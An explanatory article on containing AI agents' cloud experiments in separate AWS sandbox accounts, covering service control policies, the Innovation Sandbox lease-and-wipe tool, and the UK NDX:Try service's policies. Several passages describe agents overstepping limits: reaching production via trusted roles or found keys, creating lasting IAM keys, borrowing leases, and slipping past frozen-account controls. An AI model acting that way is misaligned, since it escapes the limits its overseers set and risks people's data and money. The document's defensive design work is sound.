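# Separate cloud accounts and guardrails for experiments run by AI agents

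## Cloud accounts, permissions and AI agents

A cloud provider rents out computers, storage and databases over the internet. Customers create, change and delete these resources by sending requests through a web page or a command, and most requests take effect within seconds or minutes. An AI agent, a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, can send the same requests. If an engineer asks an agent to try out an idea, the agent may start servers, fill a database and delete both before anyone reviews its actions.

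AI agents sometimes delete the wrong thing or run up a large bill, so some organisations let them experiment in a separate cloud account. The account has a spending limit and an end date, logs every action, and cannot reach production (the systems and data that real users depend on). The organisation keeps irreplaceable data elsewhere. How well this works depends on the provider's permission system, which at Amazon Web Services (AWS) consists of accounts, roles and several layers of policy.

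### What an account holds

A cloud account holds resources, the permissions of the people and programs that use them, and the resulting charges. According to AWS's documentation, the account owns its resources "regardless of who created the resources". If an agent creates a database and then stops running, the database remains and the account is still charged for it.

In its guide to using several accounts, AWS describes the account as the default unit for allocating costs. Service quotas, the limits on how much of a resource a customer can have, apply to each account separately, so an agent that exhausts the quota in its own account doesn't affect the quotas of other accounts. According to the same guide, a sandbox account gives the most freedom but usually has no connection to a company's internal services or data, while a development account has limited access to them. An agent's experiment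 belongs in a sandbox account if its results can be discarded.

### How an agent gets its permissions

Every request carries a credential, which is a key, token or password that lets its holder act with certain permissions. Usually a person or program first takes on a role, which is a set of permissions held for a limited time, and receives a credential that soon expires. AWS checks what the credential permits but cannot check what the caller meant to do.

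An agent on an engineer's laptop normally works with whatever credentials the laptop has. In a security blog post, AWS warns that developers often run agents with their own administrator credentials, shared development roles or even production roles. Administrators made those permissions broad because they expected a person to judge what to delete and when, but an agent can use them without a person making that judgement. Agents on hosted servers are easier to govern because the organisation picks the role, and the agent's code can request narrower credentials for a single task, such as read-only access.

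The post's main advice is to assume that an agent may use any permission it has. An agent might misread a request and treat production data as temporary files, or wrongly conclude that busy data is unused. An outsider might plant text that steers the agent (prompt injection) or tamper with a tool it uses. In each case, the credential is valid and the request looks normal.

In December 2026 AWS previewed separate identities for agents, so that several programs no longer have to share one role. According to 林 (2026), in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*, credentials in one format last at most an hour, while those in another last 12 hours by default, which administrators can shorten to one hour. Short lifetimes give a thief less time to use a stolen credential, but they do little about an agent's own mistakes, most of which take only a few seconds. A separate identity also does not reduce an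 agent's permissions by itself. An agent under a broad role keeps all of that role's permissions, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026).

### Mistakes at machine speed

Someone who deletes servers by hand selects them, reads a warning and confirms. After the third or fourth they may notice a familiar name and stop. An agent can make thousands of calls in seconds, by AWS's account, and the provider's own brakes are loose. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* gives the default limits for its rented servers, which apply per account and per region:

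| Action | Allowed at once | Then, per second |
|---|---|---|
| Terminate servers | 1,000 | 20 |
| Launch servers | 1,000 | 2 |
| Delete snapshots (copies of a disk at one moment) | 100 | 5 |

At those rates an agent could terminate 5,000 servers in about three and a half minutes. If a colleague noticed a problem after five minutes, the agent could already have deleted 1,600 snapshots, which may be the copies needed to restore the data. Launching is slower after the first burst, but 2 servers a second is still 7,200 an hour unless a service quota stops it sooner. AWS set these limits to keep the service fast and fair for all its customers, not to protect any one customer from damage.

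An agent chooses its commands as it runs, so human review tends to come too late, and a limit has to be in place before the agent starts. A person with a script can do the same damage just as quickly, but someone can read the script before it runs.

### Organisational units and the management account

A company with many AWS accounts joins them into an organisation. One of them, the management account, creates and administers the rest, called member accounts. Administrators group member accounts into organisational units (OUs) so they can apply one set of rules to each group. A company might have a Sandbox OU and a Production OU. It can nest OUs up to five levels deep below the root, which is the top of the hierarchy.

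Service control policies (SCPs) are the most important rules for agents. An SCP limits what anyone in an account can do but doesn't grant any permissions. When an administrator attaches one to an organizational unit (OU), every OU and account beneath it inherits the limits, and an account that moves to another OU comes under that OU's rules instead. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, the limits apply even to an account's own administrators and its root user, the login with full access that comes with every account. An agent with full administrator rights in a sandbox account is therefore still subject to the SCPs above it and cannot remove them from inside the account.

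SCPs do not apply to the management account, so they would not restrict an agent working there. AWS's *Best practices for the management account* advises customers to keep their resources out of the account for this reason. The agent might also be able to get into every other account. When a customer creates a member account through the AWS console, AWS automatically adds a role with full administrative permissions there. Users of the management account can assume this role if they have permission to do so, and its administrators do. The member account's SCPs do apply to the role, but they offer little protection because administrators can change SCPs from the management account.

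SCPs also do not restrict service-linked roles, through which AWS services act on a customer's behalf, or users from outside the organisation who get access through a resource's own policy. If someone switches the SCP feature off, AWS detaches every SCP in the organisation, and switching it back on does not reattach them. AWS has closed one gap by default for organisations created through its console after 10 July 2026, which start with an SCP that stops member accounts from leaving the organisation or closing themselves. Older organisations, and those created by command or code, have to add this SCP manually.

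### The permission rule

An action succeeds only if the account's own permissions allow it and every policy above the account allows it too. An explicit denial anywhere wins. AWS (2025) describes the evaluation as a sequence, which for a request inside one account runs roughly like this:

1. AWS collects every policy that applies to the request and looks for an explicit denial. If it finds even one, the request fails.
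2. It looks for an explicit allowance in the policies above the account. For SCPs, there must be one at the root, at each OU on the way down and at the account itself. (Resource control policies, a similar cap on resources rather than on users, get the same check.)
3. It looks for an allowance in the account's own permissions, normally in a policy attached to the role that is making the request. A policy attached to the resource can sometimes serve instead.
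4. If the role has a further cap of its own, such as a policy that narrows one session to read-only access, that cap must allow the action as well.

A request that nothing allows fails by default. For the common case, in which the resource has no policy of its own, the rule fits on one line:

permitted actions = (role ∩ root ∩ OU ∩ account) − denials

Each term in the brackets is the set of actions allowed at that level, and ∩ means the intersection of these sets, the actions common to all of them. AWS also calls this an intersection. Adding permissions to the role cannot allow an action that the SCPs don't allow.

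In one example from AWS's *SCP evaluation*, a policy on a Sandbox OU denies S3, AWS's file storage, and a policy on one account inside it denies EC2, AWS's rented servers. That account can use neither service, while another account in the same OU loses only S3. In another example, a policy on the root denies S3 and a Test OU allows only S3, so accounts in the Test OU can't use any service.

Every root, OU and account in AWS starts with an SCP that allows everything. Administrators can keep it and add denials, or replace it with a list of permitted services. The list of permitted services blocks each new AWS service until somebody adds it, whereas denials alone leave new services available. The list looks safer for an agent, which may well pick a service that nobody had in mind, but it will also break more experiments.

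### An agent tries to delete a production database

Suppose an agent has full administrator rights in a sandbox account. While cleaning up after an experiment, it finds the address of a production database in another account in the same organisation and sends a request to delete the database.

AWS evaluates a cross-account request in both accounts, and both evaluations must allow it, according to AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*. In the sandbox account, the agent's role allows every action on every resource, so that evaluation allows the request unless an SCP denies it. In the production account, AWS looks for a policy that allows this caller. No such policy exists, so AWS denies the request, leaving the database unchanged.

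The agent's administrator rights made no difference, because access to a resource in another account also requires permission from the account that owns it. No SCP was needed, because that access is denied by default until someone in the owning account grants it. A company therefore gets this protection even if it has never written a policy about agents.

A trusted cross-account role would allow the deletion. Suppose an engineer once created a maintenance role in the production account, gave it permission to delete databases, and named the sandbox account in its trust policy, the list of who may assume the role. The agent can then assume that role and receive temporary production credentials. AWS treats requests made with those credentials as coming from the production account and evaluates them there as usual, so the SCPs on the Sandbox OU no longer apply. An SCP on that OU could have prevented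 this by denying the agent permission to assume roles in other accounts.

An agent could also use a production credential to reach production without assuming a role. If it finds a production key in a configuration file and uses it, AWS treats the request as coming from a production user, so restrictions attached to the sandbox account don't apply. An SCP on the Production OU that denies deletion would still block the agent from deleting resources through AWS. It wouldn't help if the credential were a database password, because the agent could connect to the database directly and erase its tables without sending AWS a request to evaluate.

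Companies sometimes need to give one account limited access to another. In an AWS example, a developer has a role that allows every operation on the files in a production storage bucket in another account. The bucket's policy lets the role only read and write files, so the developer cannot delete them. But writing includes overwriting, so an agent with the same access could replace a good file with an empty one. Unless the bucket keeps old versions, the effect would be much the same as deleting the file.

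### Weaker boundaries inside one account

Separate accounts take work to set up, and a company could instead divide up a single account. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Environments (AWS accounts)*, last reviewed in July 2025, explains why the team behind the ministry's shared hosting platform gave each application its own account. The ministry's business units had tended to keep all their production applications in one account.

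The team's first worry was the blast radius, meaning how much damage one failure can do. If an administrator's key leaks from a shared account, the thief can read the sensitive data of every application in it. The team also considered dividing a single account by tags, labels that a permission policy can check, so that each team could access only its own resources. It called a single account "by far the easiest setup to have" but rejected it. Tag rules have no effect on untagged resources, and some AWS resources do not support them at all. One forgotten tag leaves a resource open to everyone in the account. In the document's example, someone trying to shut down their own team's faulty server shuts down another team's production server by mistake.

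This guidance was written for people, and agents make the problems worse. Agents create resources quickly, so they have more chances to forget a tag. An agent with permission to edit tags can also change which side of the boundary a resource is on, perhaps while trying to fix an error.

Naming rules are just as brittle. The policy on Carlos's role denies access to any bucket with "log" in its name. This would also block a bucket named "catalog" and miss a log bucket named "audit-records". Separate networks within one account restrict traffic between servers, but a command to delete a server goes to the provider's interface and need not cross that server's network. Everyone in the account also shares its quotas and request limits, however the account is divided. If an agent launches 1,000 servers in a shared account, production can then add only two a second, possibly just when it needs more.

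Another option is to give agents and engineers the same role but deny certain actions only to agents. This requires telling their requests apart. AWS can mark requests that pass through the servers it runs for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, and a policy can then deny deletion to any marked request. But according to the AWS blog post on agents, if an agent runs the same deletion from a command line, the request is not marked and the policy does not apply.

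*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) also covers the command line. Coding agents usually leave a session identifier in the settings of any program they start. A small program on the engineer's Mac reads the identifier and requests credentials labelled with the agent's name and session. The label appears in CloudTrail, AWS's log of who called which operation and when. Apple's macOS 27 lets the server verify that the request came from an untampered copy of that program. But an agent that started a command with those settings wiped would be mistaken for a person, and Steele describes the method as a way to improve operations rather than as a security control. It would be very useful for finding out which agent deleted a bucket. An account boundary applies to everyone inside the account, so it doesn't depend on identifying agents.

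The Ministry of Justice turned down a plan to give each layer of an application (database, website and so on) its own account, because the result would be too complex to maintain. Accounts are free, but defining and maintaining them takes time, and the team wrote that the trade-off was "(probably) worth it". Separate accounts also make costs easier to trace. In a shared account, AWS's data transfer charges aren't tagged, so nobody can easily tell which application a $2,048 transfer belonged to. When the team retires an application, it can close the account without hunting for leftover resources. This is especially useful for agents, because they tend to leave a lot behind.

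### Equivalents in Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure have similar containers under other names. The match is loose in places, most of all for SCPs.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container for resources and permissions | Account | Project | Subscription |
| Group of containers | Organisational unit | Folder | Management group |
| Limits set from above | Service control policy | Organisation policy; deny policy | Azure Policy |
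| Access granted at group level | SCPs grant none | Passes down to every project in the folder | Passes down to every subscription in the group |

The last row matters most for agents. In Google Cloud and Azure, an administrator can grant a role on a whole folder or management group, which then applies to everything beneath it. An agent that has its own project but holds a role on the folder above can reach every other project in that folder, including production if it is there. Whoever sets up a sandbox on either cloud has to check the grants above the container as well as those inside it.

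## Innovation Sandbox on AWS, which lends accounts and wipes them

AWS recommends keeping accounts for experiments in their own organisational unit. According to AWS's *Sandbox OU*, these accounts give engineers near-administrator rights, access to most AWS services and often both inbound and outbound internet access. Because the access is so wide, companies usually keep proprietary source code and other non-public data out of these accounts. Each engineer or small team gets an account with a budget. AWS also suggests telling people that anything they build there is temporary, and purging the accounts automatically from time to time to save money and reinforce that message.

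The rule about source code is awkward for coding agents, whose experiments often start from the company's own code. AWS would put that work in a development account. So an agent's experiment belongs in a sandbox only if it can run on public or made-up material.

In May 2025 AWS published Innovation Sandbox on AWS, a program that automates much of this advice by lending out accounts and wiping them afterwards. Customers install it in their own organisation. AWS's *Create temporary sandbox environments with configurable security and spend monitoring controls* (2025) estimates that it costs about $65 a month to run. The customers AWS quotes are all universities, including the University of East London, which uses it to manage more than 330 accounts. AWS built the program for people who sign in through a web page and read their email, and some of its controls depend on their doing both.

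### What a lease contains

A lease lends one account to one user for a fixed time and a fixed amount of spending. Managers set the terms in lease templates. According to AWS's *Manager Guide*, a template can include a maximum spend in dollars, a maximum duration in hours, and a "blueprint", which is a set of resources that the software creates in the account at the start. The template also determines whether a manager must approve each request. Managers can add actions that trigger before a limit is reached, such as an email alert at $100 or a freeze when ten hours remain.

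Both limits are optional by default, and a lease with neither runs until a manager ends it. AWS's *Administrator Guide* lists settings that make both limits required and cap them for every template. Any company that lends accounts to agents should switch these settings on.

### One account's path through the pool

To add an account to the pool, an administrator must first create it, because the software neither creates nor closes accounts. The administrator then moves it into an OU called Entry and registers it, and the software immediately wipes it so that no old resources reach a borrower. Registering the wrong account would therefore destroy its contents. According to aws-nuke's documentation, the wiping tool will not wipe any account whose alias contains "prod" or whose number is on a blocklist, although an operator can switch off the alias check.

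After a successful wipe, the account moves to the Available OU, where a service control policy denies every action to everyone except the software's roles and a few administrative ones. When an engineer requests a lease, the software assigns an account either immediately or after a manager approves the request, depending on the template. It then moves the account to the Active OU, where the deny-all policy doesn't apply, and grants the engineer access through IAM Identity Center, AWS's sign-in service.

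Once an hour, a program compares the account's spending and age with the terms of the lease. If either has passed an alert threshold, the software sends an email. If either has passed a freeze threshold, the software moves the account to the Frozen OU and withdraws the engineer's access. The resources stay in place for a manager to inspect, and a manager can unfreeze the account later.

The lease ends when spending exceeds the maximum, time runs out or a manager terminates it. The software then marks the lease as finished, revokes the borrower's access, moves the account to the CleanUp OU and requests a wipe. Nobody can reactivate the lease after that. *Lease Lifecycle*, an analysis of the source code from March 2026, describes these steps. It comes from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), which runs a modified copy of the software.

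The table combines the moves in AWS's *Account lifecycle* with the policy attachments in the installation template that AWS publishes for version 1.2.11.

| State | What moves an account there | Deny-all policy |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | An administrator, by hand | Yes |
| CleanUp | Registration, the end of a lease, or a retry after a failed wipe | Yes |
| Available | A successful wipe | Yes |
| Active | A new lease, or a manager unfreezing an old one | No |
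| Frozen | A freeze threshold, or a manager | No |
| Quarantine | A failed wipe, or a mismatch between the account's expected and actual OU | Yes |
| Exit | An administrator removing it from the pool | Yes |

Moving an account by hand can create a mismatch. The software then sends the account to Quarantine without wiping it, which is sensible because the person may have moved it to save something.

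### How the wipe works

The software cleans accounts with AWS Nuke, an open-source tool that deletes every resource it can find in an account. CDDO's analysis gives the procedure and its default settings:

1. The software checks that no other wipe of the account is under way.
2. A job in the hub account, where the software itself runs, takes on a cleaning role inside the sandbox account.
3. AWS Nuke deletes everything that isn't on its list of exceptions. Each run can last up to 60 minutes.
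4. If the run succeeds, the software waits 30 seconds and runs the tool again. Two successes in a row complete the wipe, and the account returns to the pool.
5. If the run fails, the software waits five seconds and retries. After three failures, the account goes to Quarantine.

The whole procedure can take at most 12 hours. AWS's *Account Cleaner components* gives three as the default number of successes, which differs from the default above. Administrators can change this number.

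One successful cleanup run isn't enough because deleting resources can create new ones. For example, deleting a database may leave a final snapshot, and some services write logs. The next run removes these, so an automatic final snapshot inside the account won't preserve data after the lease expires. Retrying after a failure helps when AWS won't delete one resource until another is gone.

A cleanup run that hits the 60-minute limit counts as a failure, so an account could reach Quarantine in about three hours just because it contains too much to delete in time. A person would struggle to create that many resources, but an agent might do it. At AWS's default rate of five deletions a second, one run can remove at most about 18,000 disk snapshots in a region, though each run leaves less for the next.

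In the current version, the software also checks that the account is clean after the wipe. This check matters because a successful run only means that AWS Nuke deleted everything it recognised, and according to aws-nuke's *Overview*, it probably doesn't cover every type of AWS resource. To limit what gets left behind, Innovation Sandbox blocks services that AWS Nuke doesn't support, so borrowers can't create anything in them.

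### What survives a wipe

AWS Nuke spares the parts of the account that the organisation needs in order to manage it. These include:

- the components that Innovation Sandbox installs
- the roles and identity provider that people sign in through
- the audit trails, roles and logs of Control Tower, AWS's service for setting up accounts in a standard way
- the recorders of AWS Config, which tracks changes to resources
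- OrganizationAccountAccessRole, the full-administrator role that AWS adds to member accounts

A policy in AWS's template stops borrowers from altering most of these, but it does not protect OrganizationAccountAccessRole. A borrower with permission to edit roles could apparently change who may use that role, and the change would survive the wipe and carry over into the next lease. This is an inference from the template and the list of exceptions, and there is no report of it happening. An administrator could close the gap by adding the role to the policy.

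Quarantine can also lead administrators to exempt more resources from cleaning. Most failures at registration happen because the cleaning role can't delete resources that belong to organisation-wide services, such as the threat detector GuardDuty. AWS tells administrators to check the logs for the resource types that failed, add them to the tool's filter and retry. But a filter that ignores a whole type will also ignore anything of that type that an agent creates later, so filtering by name would be safer. AWS warns that a quarantined account may still contain resources that cost money, so somebody has to deal with it fairly soon.

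### Why AWS reuses accounts

AWS's limits on closing accounts make it impractical to give each borrower a new account, though doing so would leave nothing behind from the previous one. According to AWS's *CloseAccount*, an organisation can close 250 of its member accounts or 20% of them, whichever is higher, in any 30 days, up to a maximum of 1,000. Closed accounts still count towards the organisation's account limit, and AWS deletes their contents only after 90 days.

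Agents would hit these limits sooner than people would. If a company with 500 accounts let agents use up 20 accounts a day, it would need to close 600 a month but could close only 250. A pool of a few dozen accounts, wiped every night, could handle the same work.

Closing an account does have the advantage that AWS Support can reopen it within the 90 days, while a wipe has no grace period.

### Whether freezing stops an agent

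AWS's descriptions of freezing an account are hard to reconcile. The lease template form says a freeze prevents new resource creation. *Concepts and definitions* lists stopping resources as one of the things thresholds do, and the product page promises that freezing prevents additional spend. But the *Manager Guide* warns that a frozen account may still have resources running, and that the customer will pay for them.

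Freezing an account removes the borrower's sign-in access and moves the account to another organizational unit (OU), but neither step shuts down anything running in it. How a freeze affects an agent depends on where the agent's credentials come from.

An agent on the engineer's laptop normally uses the engineer's own access. When the software freezes the account, it withdraws that access. The engineer then can't start a new session, but an open session continues until it expires. According to AWS's *Understanding authentication sessions in IAM Identity Center*, this can take up to 12 hours, and the agent could keep working until then.

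An agent on a server inside the account usually works through a role that belongs to the account. AWS keeps supplying the server with fresh credentials for that role, whether or not anyone is signed in. The deny-all policy would block the agent, but AWS's template doesn't attach it to the Frozen OU, so the agent can probably carry on as before, including starting more servers and deleting files. This is a fairly safe inference, but AWS's documentation of the software doesn't state it. CDDO describes a frozen account as having "full access but practically limited (no active user sessions)", and that practical limit doesn't apply to a program on a server. In CDDO's own service, freezing an account even loosens some limits, because the policies against expensive resources apply only to active accounts, according to CDDO's *Service Control Policies*.

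A maximum budget or duration would contain the damage, because the software keeps checking frozen leases and ends any that pass either limit. A lease with a freeze threshold but no maximum budget is riskier. AWS gives an example of such a lease, with alerts at $100, $500 and $750 and a freeze at $1,000. An agent using the account's own role could keep spending past $1,000 until a manager intervened or the lease expired.

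Ending the lease is much more effective because AWS's template applies the deny-all policy as soon as the account enters the CleanUp OU. Requests then fail whether they come from the server's role or an old session on a laptop. The server keeps running until AWS Nuke deletes it, but the agent on it can no longer change anything through AWS.

An administrator could make a freeze work the same way by attaching the deny-all policy to the Frozen OU. AWS's general procedure for cutting off an intruder, *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets*, relies on such a policy. But the deny-all policy exempts the software's administrators and not its managers, so managers could no longer inspect frozen accounts unless somebody added them to the exemptions. The policy also only blocks requests, so running servers would keep costing money until an administrator stopped them.

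### Other problems with an agent as the borrower

A lease belongs to a named person in Identity Center, and an agent working under it normally uses that person's access. The software emails its warnings to that person. If an alert arrives at two in the morning with five hours left on the lease, the person is asleep and the agent doesn't receive it. The person could put the end time in the agent's instructions or let the agent look up the lease.

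An agent could launch thousands of servers between two hourly checks unless a quota stopped it, and the spending data can lag by up to a day. A budget that works well when a student forgets to switch off one server therefore gives much weaker protection against an agent.

Agents might also borrow accounts for themselves. AWS suggests skipping approval for leases with small budgets. An agent that can use the engineer's login to the web page could request such a lease, spend the budget and request another. The software limits how many leases one person can hold at once (three by default), but its documented settings include no cap on a person's total spending over successive leases. Managers can avoid the problem by requiring approval for any lease that an agent will use. They can also make the template private, so that only managers and administrators can assign leases from it.

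No agent should run in the hub account. The software there can wipe any account in the pool and move accounts between OUs, so an agent with administrator rights in the hub could do far more damage than one in a sandbox.

### The Ministry of Justice's weekly wipe

The UK Ministry of Justice uses the same tool in a simpler way. Its application teams keep their accounts, and an automated job wipes a team's development account every Sunday at 22:00 if the team has permission to create resources by hand. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Auto-nuke and redeploy development environments on weekly basis*, a team can choose one of three settings:

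- **include**, the default, wipes the account and leaves it empty.
- **rebuild** wipes the account and then recreates whatever the team has described in Terraform, a tool that builds cloud resources from files.
- **exclude** leaves the account alone, in exceptional circumstances.

A blocklist of every production, preproduction and core account overrides all of these settings. One of the times in the ministry's schedule is probably a mistake. The schedule lists the rebuild at 12:00 on Sunday, ten hours before the wipe, which would leave teams without their resources for most of the week.

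The ministry's design has no budget and doesn't end anyone's access, so an agent that runs outside the account can start again as soon as the wipe finishes. A server that an agent creates on Monday morning lasts almost a week and one created on Sunday evening may last an hour, whereas Innovation Sandbox gives every borrower the full lease term.

The rebuild is the best part of the ministry's approach, and it suits agents well. An agent may make a dozen small changes by running commands and record none of them. After a rebuild, only the changes written into the Terraform files come back. If the application no longer works on Monday, the files were incomplete, and the team finds out within a week rather than during a real emergency. Terraform recreates a database without its data, so the team has to keep any data it needs somewhere else. A mistake in the files will also come back every week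 until somebody corrects it.

### Lost work and leftover resources

Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, calls the buildup of unused resources in sandbox accounts a common challenge. Wiping each account when its lease expires solves the problem but sometimes destroys work that somebody wanted.

Suppose an agent has a 72-hour lease and starts a 60-hour training run in hour 20, on a server that costs $2 an hour. The lease ends with 52 hours of the run complete, and the wipe deletes all of it. The company loses $104 of computing and has to start again. If the lease had no expiry, and the agent finished its run but left the server on for 90 days without anyone noticing, the company would pay $4,320 for those days.

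Expiry wastes at most roughly what the lease has already spent on computing, while a forgotten resource keeps costing money until somebody finds it. Automatic expiry is therefore the better default for agents, which may not remember in a later session what they created. The loss could be greater if the account contains something the company can't reproduce, but such things shouldn't be kept in a sandbox. aws-nuke's documentation warns against using the tool, even with filters, on any account whose contents somebody can't risk losing.

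A manager can extend a lease while it is running, but only if somebody notices in time that it is about to expire. For long experiments, it is simpler to estimate the length of the run before it starts, choose a longer lease and let the budget act as the tighter limit. A freeze shortly before the end doesn't add time, because the lease still expires on schedule.

An administrator can also eject the account from the pool to keep everything in it, but has to do so before the wipe starts, because the software won't eject an account during cleaning. AWS describes ejection on the product page as a "clear path from prototype to production-ready solutions", but advises against promoting a sandbox account to another environment in its guidance on sandbox OUs. The guidance is the better advice for agents, because somebody would have to review every role, open port and half-finished fix that the agent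 left in an ejected account. If a team rebuilds the useful part from code in a clean account, it only has to review the code.

Results should therefore leave the account while the experiment is still running, since a budget can run out at any time and the software may start the wipe at its next hourly check. The agent can push code to a repository outside the account and copy data to a storage bucket in another account. The bucket should keep old versions, and its policy should let the agent add files but not delete them. Alternatively, a program in the other account can collect the results, so the agent needs no write permission there. A long run should save its progress at regular intervals and copy each save out, so that expiry destroys an hour of work instead of two days' worth.

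## Access rules and central logs in the UK government's NDX:Try service

NDX:Try is a UK government service that lets local councils try cloud and AI products for free before they buy. The government announced the pilot in *We’re piloting NDX:Try, a new platform to help local councils* (2026). Its eight scenarios include a tool that turns meeting recordings into minutes, software for handling planning applications, and an empty AWS account. According to CDDO's *ISB Core Architecture* (2026), the service runs on a modified copy of Innovation Sandbox, version 1.1.4, so its accounts go through the same states and the same kind of wipe.

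Whoever borrows the empty account gets $50 to spend over 24 hours, and NDX's *Empty AWS Sandbox* warns them not to store important data there. For now, only local government organisations can sign up, according to NDX's *Create an account*. NDX:Try reports that more than 50 organisations are evaluating AWS. CDDO's *AWS Organization Structure* (2026) shows that on 6 March 2026, before the announcement, only 3 of the 240 accounts in the pool were on loan, while 189 were available and 46 were in quarantine. CDDO thinks most of the quarantined accounts were in a billing cooldown, which presumably keeps one borrower's late charges from counting against the next borrower's budget.

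CDDO built the service for people trying out cloud products. Users accept a usage policy, receive their credentials by email and can follow guided walkthroughs. But the credentials also work from a command line, so a user could easily give them to an AI agent.

The access rules go further than those AWS supplies with Innovation Sandbox. AWS's template does not limit server size or the choice of AI model. According to CDDO's *Terraform SCP Management* (2026), the project found AWS's rules too strict for some scenarios and lacking in cost controls, so it took over some of the policies and wrote others.

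### What the 19 policies do

In March 2026 CDDO listed 19 SCPs. One is AWS's default, which allows everything. Control Tower supplies four, and eight come from Landing Zone Accelerator, an AWS tool that sets up an organisation from configuration files. Those twelve mostly protect the accounts that run the service. The other six limit borrowers:

| Policy | What it denies | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
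| Restrictions | Other regions, costlier AI models, long-term purchases, sharing with other accounts | Whole pool |
| Supported services | Every service outside a list of about 140 | Whole pool |
| Protected controls | Changes to the software's own roles and to Control Tower's logging | Whole pool |
| Compute costs | Large servers, disks and databases | Accounts on loan |
| Service costs | Costly services, such as data warehouses and AI training | Accounts on loan |
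| Deny-all | Everything, except to administrators | Idle accounts |

The region rule confines borrowers to AWS's data centres in Virginia and Oregon. AWS applies many service quotas to each region separately, so an agent with access to a dozen regions could use the same quota a dozen times. The wipe also works from a list of regions and would miss anything outside them. CDDO exempts Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, from the region rule because Bedrock can pass a request from one region to another. A borrower could therefore probably store a customised model, for example, in Bedrock in a third region, and the wipe would leave it there.

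The restrictions policy also denies purchases that would outlast the lease. For example, reserving a server commits the buyer to pay for one or three years, and deleting everything in the account doesn't cancel that commitment. AWS's version of the policy also blocks domain registrations and stops borrowers from creating IAM users, which can hold permanent keys. Without that last rule, an agent could create a key and keep using it after the engineer's session had expired.

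### The denial of everything

The policy on idle accounts has a single statement with four parts:

| Part | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Deny | Overrides any permission in the account |
| Action | * | Covers every operation |
| Resource | * | Covers everything in the account |
| Condition | The caller's role matches none of four name patterns | Exempts administrators |

The four patterns cover these roles:

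- roles whose names start with `InnovationSandbox-ndx`, which the lending software uses
- the role that NDX's own administrators get when they sign in
- roles whose names start with `stacksets-exec-`, through which AWS sets up the same resources in many accounts
- `AWSControlTowerExecution`, through which Control Tower manages accounts

The policy denies every action to callers that don't match at least one of the patterns. The asterisk after "Action" covers reading as well as writing, so an agent in a locked account can't even list the files in a bucket, although CDDO calls the policy "write protection" and describes locked accounts as read-only. The UK Ministry of Justice warns staff about the same problem with one of its own SCPs and tells them to consult the policy document instead of treating the policy's name as a complete description.

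### The list of services that the wipe can delete

The supported-services policy also has a single deny rule, but it uses `NotAction` where the deny-all policy uses `Action`, so it denies every operation except those listed. Most entries cover a whole service, such as `ec2:*` for servers or `s3:*` for file storage. The same four groups of administrator roles are exempt.

AWS's current version has 133 entries. CDDO gives about 130 services in one place and about 140 in another. The difference may be due to nine operations that CDDO added because some scenarios needed them. They come from Textract, a service that extracts text from scanned documents.

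A lease's expiry reliably ends an experiment only if the wipe that follows deletes everything the agent created. Suppose AWS launches a new kind of database that AWS Nuke can't delete yet. Under NDX's policy, an agent that tries to create one gets an error at the start of the experiment, when somebody can still choose another service. If the policy denied only the services known to be a problem, the agent could create the database. The wipe at the end of the lease would then finish without an error, and the database would keep running up charges in an account that somebody else might borrow next.

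A borrower may not be able to use every feature of a service on the list. Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, is listed because AWS Nuke can delete Redshift clusters, but the service-costs policy blocks borrowers from creating them. An agent that relied on the list to learn what it may do would therefore be wrong about some actions.

The list can also permit resources that AWS Nuke cannot delete, because the list permits whole services, while AWS Nuke deletes particular types of resource. If AWS adds a new type of resource to EC2, `ec2:*` permits it immediately, whether or not AWS Nuke can delete it.

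A harder problem is that AWS lets customers make some things impossible to delete. AWS's restrictions policy blocks several of these features, including legal holds on stored files and locks on backup vaults. But it doesn't block `s3:PutObjectRetention`, which can stop anyone, even the account's root user, from deleting a file until a set date. An agent asked to keep its results safe could set a date ten years away. The wipe would then fail and the account would go to quarantine, possibly for the whole ten years. This is an inference from the policy's text, and there is no report of it happening. An administrator could prevent it by denying that operation and the similar one that sets a default retention period for a bucket.

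AWS's list helpfully leaves out STS, the service that issues temporary credentials for roles, so borrowers can't use it to assume a role in another account. An agent couldn't assume a forgotten maintenance role in production, even if the role's trust policy named the sandbox account. NDX's list is longer and may include STS, so an administrator would have to check the live policy.

### Limits on machine size

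The compute-costs policy has nine statements, most of which limit one kind of resource:

| Resource | What a borrower can create |
|---|---|
| Servers | 15 small and medium types, the largest with 4 virtual processors and 16 GB of memory |
| Disks | Up to 500 GB each, excluding the high-performance types io1 and io2 |
| Managed databases | The t3 and t4g families, and the two smallest sizes of three larger families |
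| Caches | The t3 and t4g families, and one size each of two larger families |
| Groups of servers for Kubernetes, a system for running containers | Up to 5 servers per group |
| Groups of servers that grow with demand | Up to 10 servers per group |
| Lambda functions kept ready in advance | None |

One statement denies any server type outside the 15, and a second denies GPU servers, bare-metal servers and very large ones. The second currently has no effect because none of those is among the 15. It would still deny them if somebody loosened the first, perhaps to let an agent finish a job that had run out of memory.

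These limits apply to each resource separately, because an SCP checks one request at a time and doesn't count what the account already has. An agent could therefore start 50 permitted servers, or create 10 groups of 10. CDDO estimates that the size limits keep server costs to about $77 a day, which can only be true if something else limits the number of servers, most likely the account's service quotas. So anyone who copies the policy should check the quotas too.

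The service-costs policy blocks costly operations by name. For SageMaker, AWS's service for building AI models, CDDO lists training jobs, tuning jobs and the endpoints that serve finished models. The list omits SageMaker's notebook servers, which also come in expensive GPU versions and aren't covered by the limits on EC2 server types. A person who can't start a training job will probably ask for help, but an agent may well try a notebook server next. It would be safer to deny the whole service except for the operations a scenario needs.

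### The block on costlier AI models

NDX's restrictions policy denies requests on Bedrock to Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, two of Anthropic's more expensive model lines. Borrowers can still use cheaper models, including Anthropic's Haiku and Amazon's Nova. This helps limit spending by agents, because an agent that builds a chatbot may test it with thousands of paid requests. The policy also affects any agent that itself runs on Bedrock in the borrowed account, but not an agent on an engineer's laptop that gets its model directly from Anthropic.

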